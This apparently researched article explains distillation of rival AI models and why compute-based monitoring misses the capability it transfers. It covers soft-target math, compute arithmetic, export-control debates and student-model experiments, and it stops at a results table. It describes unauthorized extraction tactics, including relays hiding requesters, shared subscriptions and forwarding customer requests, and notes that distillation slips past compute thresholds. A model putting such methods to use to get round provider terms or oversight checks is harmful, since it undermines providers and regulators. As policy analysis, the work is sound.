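# Distillation from a rival's deployed AI models as a hidden source of capability

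## What distillation is and what compute-based monitoring measures

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The same technique works on a competitor's model, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their strongest systems and customers can keep every answer. US companies and government agencies say that Chinese developers have collected such answers on a large scale since late 2024 and trained their own models on them. The Chinese government rejects the accusations, and analysts disagree about how much capability the Chinese developers gained.

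The dispute matters to anyone trying to judge from outside what an AI developer can build. Analysts and governments do this largely through compute-based monitoring, which means inferring what a developer can build from its chips, data centers, electricity and training computation. The method assumes that a model's abilities come from its developer's own computation. If the model learned some of its abilities from another company's model, the estimate leaves out that contribution, because the computation behind it ran on the other company's chips. It is much harder to say how large that contribution is.

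### From output probabilities to text

Distillation predates chatbots. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used it to address a practical problem at Google. The most accurate systems were very large networks, or groups of networks with averaged predictions, and these were too expensive to run for large numbers of users. The researchers instead trained a small network to match both the larger system's output probabilities and the correct answers.

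Those probabilities hold more information than a label does. An image classifier that sees a BMW gives almost all of its probability to the right class, but it still rates "garbage truck" many times more likely than "carrot". The ratios among the wrong answers show how the large network generalizes, and Hinton and colleagues used the whole set of probabilities as "soft targets" for the small one. Since the wrong answers often have probabilities too close to zero to affect training, they added a temperature T to the formula that turns the network's raw scores z into probabilities q:

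q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the scores for car, truck and carrot are 10, 3 and −2. At T = 1, car gets a probability of 99.9%, truck about 0.09% and carrot about 0.0006%. At T = 5, the probabilities are roughly 75%, 18% and 7%, so those for truck and carrot are large enough for the student to learn from. The student trains at the high temperature and then runs at T = 1.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training material. After they corrected a single bias setting for that digit, the smaller network still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The large network's probabilities for images of other digits had contained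 enough information about what a 3 looks like.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. A developer that can see the teacher's probabilities can apply the 2015 method almost unchanged, by training the student to bring its distribution q closer to the teacher's distribution p at every position. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ_v p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)], summed over the whole vocabulary. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this white-box distillation, because it requires access to the teacher's internals.

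A rival seldom sees the teacher's token probabilities. It reaches the teacher through an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a provider's model, and gets back mostly text. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that many providers used to return token probabilities but have restricted them because of the risk of extraction. Even where the probabilities are visible, the teacher and student may split text into different tokens, in which case their probabilities do not line up.

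Black-box distillation uses only the teacher's text. Usually the developer collects questions x, records the teacher's answers y, and adjusts the student so that each token of the recorded answer becomes more probable. Formally, this minimizes −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_<t), where y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. At each position the student receives only the token the teacher wrote, whereas white-box training would supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This gives the student less information, so the choice of questions matters more. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers responded by moving from compressing a whole network to drawing out particular skills with carefully written prompts. They often start from a small set of seed examples and have the teacher generate many more.

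### Three uses of a teacher's text

In the simplest form of distillation, the student model trains on questions paired with the teacher's finished answers and learns to produce similar answers.

A developer can also train the student to imitate reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer. Libon and colleagues call these an especially rich training signal, since the student learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. Providers also guard these traces most closely. OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning, and Anthropic does the same for Claude 4.

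Finally, the teacher can act as a grader. In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. The teacher's marks on those attempts can serve as the reward, so the student gets correction on its own mistakes. Chi and colleagues get a similar effect from stored text. They train a second model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and reward the student for answers that the second model scores as the teacher's. The developer queries the teacher once per question and uses the stored answers to produce rewards throughout training.

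*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes requests of all three kinds in traffic that the company attributes to Chinese developers. It also mentions using a teacher model to write problems for reinforcement learning, which requires tens of thousands of them.

A small coding problem makes this more concrete. A developer asks the teacher for a Python function that finds the second-largest number in a list, counting repeated numbers once. The teacher sends back some working and a line or two of code, and the developer's software saves a record like this:

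| Part of the record | Content | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Return the second-largest distinct number in the list xs, or None if there is none | Input to the student |
| Reasoning trace | Repeats count once, so turn the list into a set. With fewer than two numbers left, return None. Otherwise sort and take the last but one. | Text to imitate |
| Answer | `s = sorted(set(xs)); return s[-2] if len(s) > 1 else None` | Text to imitate |
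| Test | For the list [3, 5, 5] the result must be 3 | The developer discards the record if the code fails |

With grading, the teacher would score the student's own attempt. If the student sorts the list and takes the second-to-last number without removing repeats, it gets 5 for the list in the table. The teacher might give that attempt 2 points out of 10, and training would then make similar attempts less likely. For code, a developer can often check an attempt by running tests, without a teacher. A teacher's grades are probably more useful for tasks such as explaining or summarizing, which have no such tests.

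A recorded answer also remains available after the request ends. A former Alibaba engineer, speaking anonymously in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, said this is what attracts teams short of computing power. An American model answers a difficult question once, and the Chinese team keeps the answer and trains a local system around it.

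### From chips to expected capability

Developers typically train a model on records of this kind late in its development. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, teaches a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of general text. The later stages, called post-training, teach skills and behavior such as following instructions or fixing a program. Both consist of arithmetic, which analysts count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the number of these operations used to train it.

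Governments took an interest in training compute because figures for it are easier to obtain than those for the alternatives. Ansari (2026) gives the standard reasons in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Large training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, governments can withhold advanced chips, and operations can be counted in a way that ideas and data cannot. These reasons led to the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or treaty limit applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

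Outside estimates of computing capacity usually start with data center buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how Epoch, a research organization that tracks AI hardware and models, makes these estimates. Its analysts find data centers through news, permits and satellite images, and recognize them by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, the analysts can use cooling capacity to estimate the power of the computing equipment, and from that the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

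A hypothetical site with 100 MW of computing equipment, all built around Nvidia's H100 chip, illustrates the remaining steps. Each chip draws 700 watts, or about 1,450 watts with its share of servers and networking under Epoch's overhead factors, so the site holds about 69,000 chips. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the 8-bit precision common in frontier training. Large training runs achieve 30 to 50% of that peak, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. At 40%, training on the whole site for ninety days takes about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, some forty times the EU threshold. When a developer publishes the size of its model and its training data, analysts prefer to estimate compute without counting chips, by allowing six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside the model) for each token of training text.

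The last step, from FLOP to ability, is the least precise. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* starts from the observation that models with more training compute perform better. Scaling laws predict benchmark scores from compute fairly well within one family of models, but across developers with different data and methods, Epoch AI claims only that the two remain correlated. Its analysts sometimes also estimate a model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores. They would overestimate the compute of a student model that owed some of its scores to a teacher, unless they compared it with models that had the same advantage.

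Measuring compute involves plenty of ordinary error. Epoch AI gives a margin of error of a factor of 3 in either direction for its firmest figures and about 31 for its most speculative ones, including GPT-4's. As of 6 November 2026, its catalogue of data centers covered an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 78%, and Epoch AI notes that it often cannot tell who is using a given site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. They also cite Epoch AI's work tracing chips to owners, which identified the owning company for 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips and attributed another 1.12 million to China.

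Better images and sales records would shrink those errors but would not help with distillation, because no step in the chain accounts for text that came from a rival's model. Analysts do count a pre-trained model that a developer builds on, since its parameters become part of the new model, which is never true of a teacher's parameters. Ansari lists distillation among the ways around a compute threshold and finds that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical means of checking for it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues more generally that distillation separates what a deployed model can do from the original training run.

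Chips still matter when a developer uses distillation. The student model needs pre-training before a teacher's answers are much use, and running the finished model for users also takes computing power. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, though the company has long supported export controls and has an interest in that conclusion. The Straits Times also reports that distillation cannot remove the need for advanced computing power. Monitoring a developer's compute is therefore still informative, but distillation weakens the link between its hardware and the quality of its models by an unknown amount.

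### Stolen weights, and the question of permission

Distillation differs from stealing a model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Someone who copies the weight files has the model itself and can run it at once, with every ability intact. A distiller never gets the files, which stay on the provider's servers, and must train a student model to approximate some of the teacher's behavior. Hinton and colleagues anticipated this distinction when they remarked that people tend to equate a network's knowledge with its parameter values, but can also see it as a mapping from inputs to outputs. Distillation samples that mapping one question at a time. Anyone can download, run and test an open-weight model, so there is nothing to steal, and a developer who uses one as a teacher can see all its probabilities.

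Distillation is unauthorized when it breaks the terms of use or access rules set by the teacher model's owner. A company needs no one else's permission to distill its own model, and Anthropic says that frontier developers do so routinely. OpenAI's terms restrict outsiders from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. Anthropic also offers no commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Companies tend to call unauthorized distillation a "distillation attack", though much of what that term implies is disputed.

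A breach of terms is not automatically a crime. The Straits Times says that distillation is not illegal, and US officials have claimed only that some of the conduct could amount to theft of intellectual property. The training method doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since a record like the one above looks the same whoever made it. The evidence of a breach is mostly in how the developer got access. Companies report the size of suspected cases in exchanges, each consisting of one request to a model and its response. Many of the disputed requests came through "transfer stations", the trade's term for resellers or relays that pass requests to a US model while hiding who sent them.

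### Timeline

- January 2025: DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.
- April 2025: Alibaba researchers describe using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen family, according to The Straits Times.
- January 2026: Eight Chinese government agencies publish an industrial AI policy that includes support for distillation, without telling companies to distill American models.
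- 23 February 2026: Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of unauthorized distillation of Claude.
- July 2026: US Commerce Department officials raise the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who defend distillation as a standard technique, The Straits Times reports.
- 23 July 2026: US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent writes that sanctions are possible where covert, industrial-scale distillation becomes theft of intellectual property.
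- September 2026: The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accuse China-based companies of "malicious" distillation in a joint advisory that also calls the technique legitimate, as reported by Kobie (2026), in *What is AI distillation?*.
- 16 November 2026: The US government says it will further restrict China's access to advanced chips.
- 17 November 2026: Reuters reports on its review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that bear on distillation, a day before an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen at which Presidents Trump and Xi expect to meet.

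## Why training on a rival's outputs barely changes a compute estimate

When a developer trains a student model on a teacher's answers, it runs ordinary training operations on its own chips, and a careful compute estimate would include them. But these operations are few compared with those in pre-training. Building a model that could give those answers took far more computation, which was done earlier on another company's chips.

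### Training on 151 million exchanges

Training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens. Generating text takes about 2 × N × D, because each active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token. Training adds another 4 × N × D because the software must also work backwards through the network to adjust the parameters. N includes only active parameters because many recent models use a small part of the network for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek developed into R1, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

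The formulas underestimate compute for some models. V3 does unusually many calculations to relate each token to earlier ones, and Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates that V3 uses about twice the usual amount of compute to generate answers of around 4,000 tokens.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and the example below uses that number. Outsiders do not know how much text those exchanges held, how much of it Alibaba trained on, or how large the student model was. The example uses a student the size of DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek published the figures needed for the comparison, and assumes values for the amount of text and the share used in training.

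| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 151 million | Anthropic's count |
| Tokens per exchange | 5,000 | Assumption |
| Share of tokens used in training | 100% | Assumption |
| Passes through the data | 1 | Assumption |
| Student's active parameters | 37 billion | Assumption: same size as DeepSeek-V3 |
| Tokens from the teacher | 7.6 × 10^11 | Calculation |
| Compute to train on them | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | Calculation |
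| Pre-training tokens | 14.8 trillion | DeepSeek's figure for V3 |
| Pre-training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Calculation |
| Addition to pre-training compute | 5% | Calculation |

The 5% is 0.76 trillion tokens divided by 14.8 trillion. The student's size cancels out because the same network is used in both kinds of training, so a student ten times larger would give the same percentage.

The addition is also small in chip time. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, and reported that each trillion tokens took 3.7 days, or about 180,000 chip-hours. At that speed, training on the teacher's answers would take 2.8 days, after about 55 days of pre-training. It would cost about $270,000 at Epoch AI's price of $2 per chip-hour. The hypothetical 100 MW site in the previous section has 69,000 H100s and could do the work in about two hours at the same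 speed per chip.

### Longer exchanges and discarded data

The length of an exchange is the least certain assumption. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes 5,000 tokens for a typical example in R1's training data but 10,000 for an exchange with Claude. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange in his newsletter Interconnects. The share of the text that a developer keeps matters just as much. The table shows how both affect the addition to V3's pre-training compute.

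| Tokens per exchange | 10% kept | 50% kept | All kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 25,000 | 2.6% | 13% | 26% |

Epoch AI's firmest estimates of training compute have a margin of a factor of 3 either way, which is too wide to reveal an addition of 26%. Estimates accurate to within a few percent would reveal it. If an outsider estimated V3's training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with Epoch's margin, the range would run from about 1.1 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, and a figure 26% higher would still be well within it.

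The real figure probably lies toward the left of the table. Lambert writes in Interconnects that most distillation uses a lot of the teacher's text to clean and refine existing data, and yields only a few good training tokens. Asking the teacher for a grade may yield none. In a long coding session, each new request usually repeats the conversation so far, so adding up the tokens across exchanges counts the same text many times.

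Known training sets are also much smaller than 7.6 × 10^11 tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on about 800,000 examples to make R1. Epoch AI estimates that this set had 6.4 billion tokens, assuming 8,000 per example. DeepSeek trained on it twice, which by the same formula took about 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.1% of V3's pre-training compute. The corresponding set for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, had 20 billion tokens, and he thinks ten times as many would be reasonable. Training a student of V3's size on 200 billion tokens would add 1.4% to its pre-training compute.

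*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses R1's training set to make the opposite point. It starts from Lambert's estimate that Anthropic's February accusations against three developers covered 150 to 400 billion tokens, and argues that even a third of this would exceed R1's 6.4 billion "by orders of magnitude". A third would be 8 to 21 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. The paper also compares raw traffic with a filtered dataset. Still, the volumes suggest that the developers had plenty of material to choose from.

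A student would need to train on about 3 billion exchanges of 5,000 tokens each, twenty times the number Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, to use about as much compute as pre-training. A developer could use more of a teacher's text by mixing it into earlier stages of training. Beren (2026), who works at Zyphra, an AI developer that itself distills from other companies' models, reports in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that such data helps most in those stages. But the teacher's text may replace other text there. D, the number of training tokens, would then stay the same, and so would training compute, because the compute per token doesn't depend on who wrote the text.

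### What the provider's chips do

The teacher also uses compute to produce the answers. This takes 2 operations per active parameter per token, while training the student takes 6, so a teacher three times the student's size uses about as much compute to write an answer as the student uses to learn from it. Anthropic does not publish Claude's size, but if Claude had 200 billion active parameters, which is purely an assumption, processing all 7.6 × 10^11 tokens would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much as training the student. The difference in chip time is probably larger, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

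The rival's model generates its outputs in the data centers of the provider or its cloud partners. CNAS points out that this work runs on US infrastructure and leaves Chinese developers' scarce chips free for other uses. An analyst watching Chinese data centers can't see it, and one watching American data centers would see only a company serving its customers.

Even if analysts counted the compute used to generate the answers, the student's total in the example would rise by less than a tenth. Most of the compute behind the teacher goes into developing it. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024.

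There is no obvious rule for how much of a teacher model's training compute to count toward its student's total. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and, speculatively, that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' reasoning traces. If this is true and o1 was the teacher, counting all of o1's training compute would multiply R1's total by eleven, while counting only the compute used to generate the answers would hardly change it. Neither total would depend on how much R1 learned from o1.

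The answers also cost money, and can cost more than the computing. The September joint advisory from NSA, CISA and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million as misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. The agencies do not say how large that cost was. The quoted figure was always narrow. Epoch AI's similar estimate for V3 covers only the rental value of the chips during training, not experiments or staff.

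OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1 in January 2025. At that price, 7.6 × 10^11 tokens would cost $45 million, more than eight times the $5.3 million that Epoch AI estimates for V3's pre-training. A real distiller would probably pay far less, because much of the text in an exchange is the customer's input, which providers charge less for, and the agencies describe teams of developers sharing subscriptions bought in bulk. A count of chips would not include these payments, but investigators could still trace them through bank and account records.

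A developer short of chips may readily pay such a bill. Lambert writes in Interconnects that some organizations have more money than they can spend on computing for research, because they cannot get the hardware. Buying answers lets them benefit from someone else's chips without a large upfront commitment. He calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" for Chinese developers and everyone else.

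### What the student can skip

Developers spend far more on finding out how to train a model than on the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculated final runs' share of spending on research computing at three companies, using stock-market filings from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, unreleased models and producing training data.

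If a teacher's answers let a developer avoid even a modest part of that, the saving would be many times the 5% that the answers add to training. A team that can see how a leading model plans a long programming task doesn't have to find a workable approach by trial and error. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should therefore put a larger share of their computing into final runs. Z.ai doesn't fit this prediction. MiniMax does, but its figure depends heavily on one family of video models and drops to about 12% without them. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive and note that a follower can also learn from published papers, rumors and the mere knowledge that something is possible.

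Distillation can also replace training data written by people. Beren says Western developers pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. He says Chinese developers get similar material from American models because it is cheaper and easier. CNAS sees the small size of China's expert-data industry as a sign that Chinese developers may depend on distillation. Beren thinks China has enough experts to build such an industry quickly if it had to, though he admits he does not know the Chinese market well. In either case, distillation saves wages, which compute estimates do not include.

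A third saving comes at the start of reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training favors those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Suppose the groups contain 64 attempts, as Epoch AI assumes for R1, and the model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 tries. The chance that a group contains at least one success is

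1 − 0.999^64 ≈ 6%

so the developer wastes about 94% of the groups. If the model first trains on a teacher's worked solutions and its success rate rises to one in ten, nearly every group contains a success. The developer then gets about sixteen times as many useful groups from the same amount of generated text.

Beren argues that developers can manage without a rival's outputs. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model from V3 by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions. A developer can also have its own model make many attempts and train it on the correct ones, which takes some extra computing. Beren adds that building varied practice tasks and reliable automatic checks is usually harder than getting the first successes.

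*DeepSeek R1*, an online technical summary, lists 101,000 H800-hours for training R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and 41,000 for training the final R1. A developer with a good outside teacher might have skipped R1-Zero and the data creation, saving 106,000 hours. That is more than two thirds of R1's post-training compute but only about 4% of V3's pre-training compute. The saving may well be larger for current models, because developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning. At $2 an hour, the listed hours come to about $294,000, while Epoch AI had estimated roughly $1 million from DeepSeek's published description of the method. Outside estimates of post-training can therefore be wrong by more than the entire cost of training on a teacher's answers.

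None of these savings changes the number of chips a developer has. A developer that avoids a month of failed experiments will probably use its chips for something else, such as training a larger model or serving more customers. Analysts who instead estimate compute from a model's size and training data would also miss the saving, because their formula leaves out experiments and covers only the final training run.

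### What still takes chips

A developer that trains on a rival's outputs still has to pre-train its own model well. Epoch AI observes that reinforcement learning works much better on a strong pre-trained model, because the model succeeds more often and gets more feedback. In the example, pre-training takes about twenty times as much compute as generating the answers, and the developer must supply all of the pre-training compute.

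A lab that trains on a rival's answers must also run its own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that R1-Zero generated about 2 trillion tokens of attempts during reinforcement learning and used 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly four times the compute needed to train on the answers in the example. The estimate depends on a guess about the number of problems per training step and could easily be double the true figure. Lambert stresses in Interconnects that another model cannot write these attempts, since the student has to learn from its own mistakes. His *How distillation is used today* describes fine-tuning on a frontier model's answers as only the start of a long process, followed by generating and filtering more data and a great deal of reinforcement learning.

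Beren treats reinforcement learning as separate from distillation, which is right when a program can check the answer. Otherwise, a teacher model can grade the student's attempts. CNAS gives the example of converting a whole codebase to another programming language, where only a very capable model can tell whether everything still works. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, used Claude to judge model outputs. Such grading adds little to the student's training compute, because the student trains on its own text. Distillation through grading is therefore even harder to see in a compute estimate than distillation through copied answers.

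Finally, the developer needs chips to run the finished model for its users. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of this work to Claude as well, by secretly forwarding customers' requests, and that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. Forwarding on this scale would have saved Moonshot very little hardware. At 5,000 tokens per request, a model with 37 billion active parameters would need about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP to handle these requests. Two H800s could do this in ten days at 5% of their top speed, although a model of V3's total size needs more than two chips just to fit in memory. The stored conversations were probably more valuable to Moonshot than the hardware savings, since Anthropic says that Moonshot used some of them to extract reasoning traces for training.

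### Does distillation itself need advanced chips?

In its February post, Anthropic argued that observers wrongly conclude that US export controls on chips have failed when they see strong models from companies with limited hardware. In the company's view, that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models through distillation. Anthropic added that extraction at scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), repeats this claim, citing Anthropic. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of chips required.

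Collecting the rival's answers takes the developer almost no compute. Ordinary servers can send the requests, and at about four characters per token, the full 7.6 × 10^11 tokens come to about 3 terabytes of text, which fits on one hard drive. Training on them takes 136,000 H800-hours in the example, which a developer with only 256 of the chips could finish in 22 days. With 25,000 tokens per exchange and nothing discarded, the same 256 chips would need less than four months. A developer with too few chips for this training could not have pre-trained a student model of that size either.

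The arithmetic contradicts Anthropic's argument about collecting and copying answers, but the argument is much stronger when applied to the rest of building and running the student model. Export controls can limit the student's size, how much reinforcement learning it gets and how many people can use it. They can also limit distillation through grading, because the student must write an attempt before the teacher can grade it. In September, Anthropic described distillation as a way to gain capabilities with a fraction of the computing power that independent development would take, which fits the arithmetic better than its February wording.

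Lambert reaches a similar policy conclusion without claiming that extraction needs chips. He writes that getting access to a banned API is far easier than smuggling in and installing tens of thousands of processors, so he expects limits on chip sales to have much more effect than attempts to stop distillation. Reuters reporters, in The Straits Times, instead emphasize the risk that distillation could undercut the chip controls. Both can be true, since the controls may still hold back a Chinese developer but affect its models less than its chip count would suggest.

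### Compute as an upper bound

Analysts can use compute to argue that a developer is unlikely to have passed a certain level of capability. They estimate the largest training run its chips allow, look at the best models others have trained with that much compute, and conclude that the developer's next model will not be far ahead of them. This limit was always loose because algorithms improve. Distillation loosens it further, because a model trained with a teacher's help may perform as well as one trained without a teacher on several times as much compute.

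If m is that multiple and C is the student's own training compute, the student performs as though its developer had used m × C. In the worked example, an analyst with perfect information would raise C by 5%, from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. But if m were 3, the model would perform like one trained without a rival's outputs on about 10^25 FLOP, so the analyst would greatly underestimate its capability despite measuring the compute correctly.

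The value of m is uncertain and probably differs from skill to skill. The evidence, which Epoch AI calls patchy, weakly suggests that distillation can save a developer several times the compute across a broad range of abilities, but probably not ten times, with much larger savings possible for narrow skills. A gain of that size would matter given the gap in hardware between countries. A Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, an online journal of national security law, gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, a ratio of about five to one. However, national totals are a poor guide to any particular training run, and a strong model from a small compute budget could equally be the result of better algorithms or undeclared chips.

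An upper bound on capability therefore has to account for both the developer's compute and the best teacher it can access, which may not be the best model in existence. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. A teacher also cannot have contributed if it came out after the student's training had finished. For this reason, Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 is unlikely to have had any effect on Moonshot's Kimi K3, but the US agencies state that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of Fable 5 data. Analysts who disagree about whether a teacher contributed will also disagree about what the developer could have achieved with its own chips.

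CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distill freely from that developer's model. Even a company that never sent a request to Claude may therefore have benefited from it indirectly.

The teacher's own level doesn't set a firm limit either. The paper *Distillation Scaling Laws* includes cases in which a student outperforms its teacher. Lambert gives the commercial example of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus. He attributes this largely to good distillation from Opus within the company. A student can also improve through its own reinforcement learning after it has learned what it can from the teacher. A strong teacher is therefore a reason to raise the estimate of what a developer with few chips can build, but there is no formula like 6 × N × D for how far to raise it.

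## What experiments show about how much capability outputs can transfer

The most direct way to measure what a student model gains from its teacher is to run an experiment in which both models and the training data are known. In 2023, the first students of ChatGPT learned its style of writing but little of its ability. By 2025, students of moderate size came close to their teachers in competition mathematics, and one group got much of that gain from only 1,000 examples. It is much less clear how far these results apply to a company that trains one of the world's largest models on a rival's answers.

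### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on text from OpenAI's systems. Two of the best-known resulting models were Vicuna and Stanford's Alpaca. Vicuna's developers, using GPT-4 as the judge, claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage.

For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

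The students did much worse on tests with definite answers. Training on the conversations did not improve their factual knowledge, coding or problem solving, and sometimes lowered their scores. The researchers also tried a narrower training set of 6,000 short factual questions and answers, which ChatGPT wrote in the style of a benchmark called Natural Questions. The table shows the benchmark scores of two sizes of LLaMA, Meta's open model. ChatGPT scored 31.

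| Training data from ChatGPT | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on the narrow set closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and almost two thirds for the larger one, even though the set had far fewer examples than the conversation data.

The crowd workers had mostly rewarded style. Before training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% rate for a second ChatGPT answer to the same question. When asked how a certain reinforcement learning algorithm improves on an older one, the trained model gave an answer with the same structure as ChatGPT's (an opening paragraph, a list and a summary), but the content was completely wrong.

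Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. Starting from a larger pre-trained model helped much more than adding ChatGPT data. They also suggested that training a model on answers beyond its knowledge could teach it to guess.

The paper's title is harsher than its findings. Gudibande and colleagues also wrote that a developer with an equally good base model could easily copy another model's behavior. They did not use the teacher as a grader or collect data more selectively, and they said that either might change the result. Since then, base models have become much stronger, and developers have begun to train students on long reasoning traces.

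### Training smaller models on DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek reported a far more successful experiment in *DeepSeek R1*, its paper on the R1 model. The company generated about 800,000 examples with R1 and fine-tuned six smaller open models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. Each smaller model trained on the data two or three times and had no reinforcement learning afterwards. The paper's sample training records contain long reasoning traces, even for a request to write a short poem.

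The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from an American high-school competition, MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions. LiveCodeBench tests programming. The table includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a strong model from 2024 that did not write long reasoning traces.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
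|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's outputs | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's outputs | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 14B, trained on R1's outputs | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's outputs | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 8B, trained on R1's outputs | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Llama 70B, trained on R1's outputs | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
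| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
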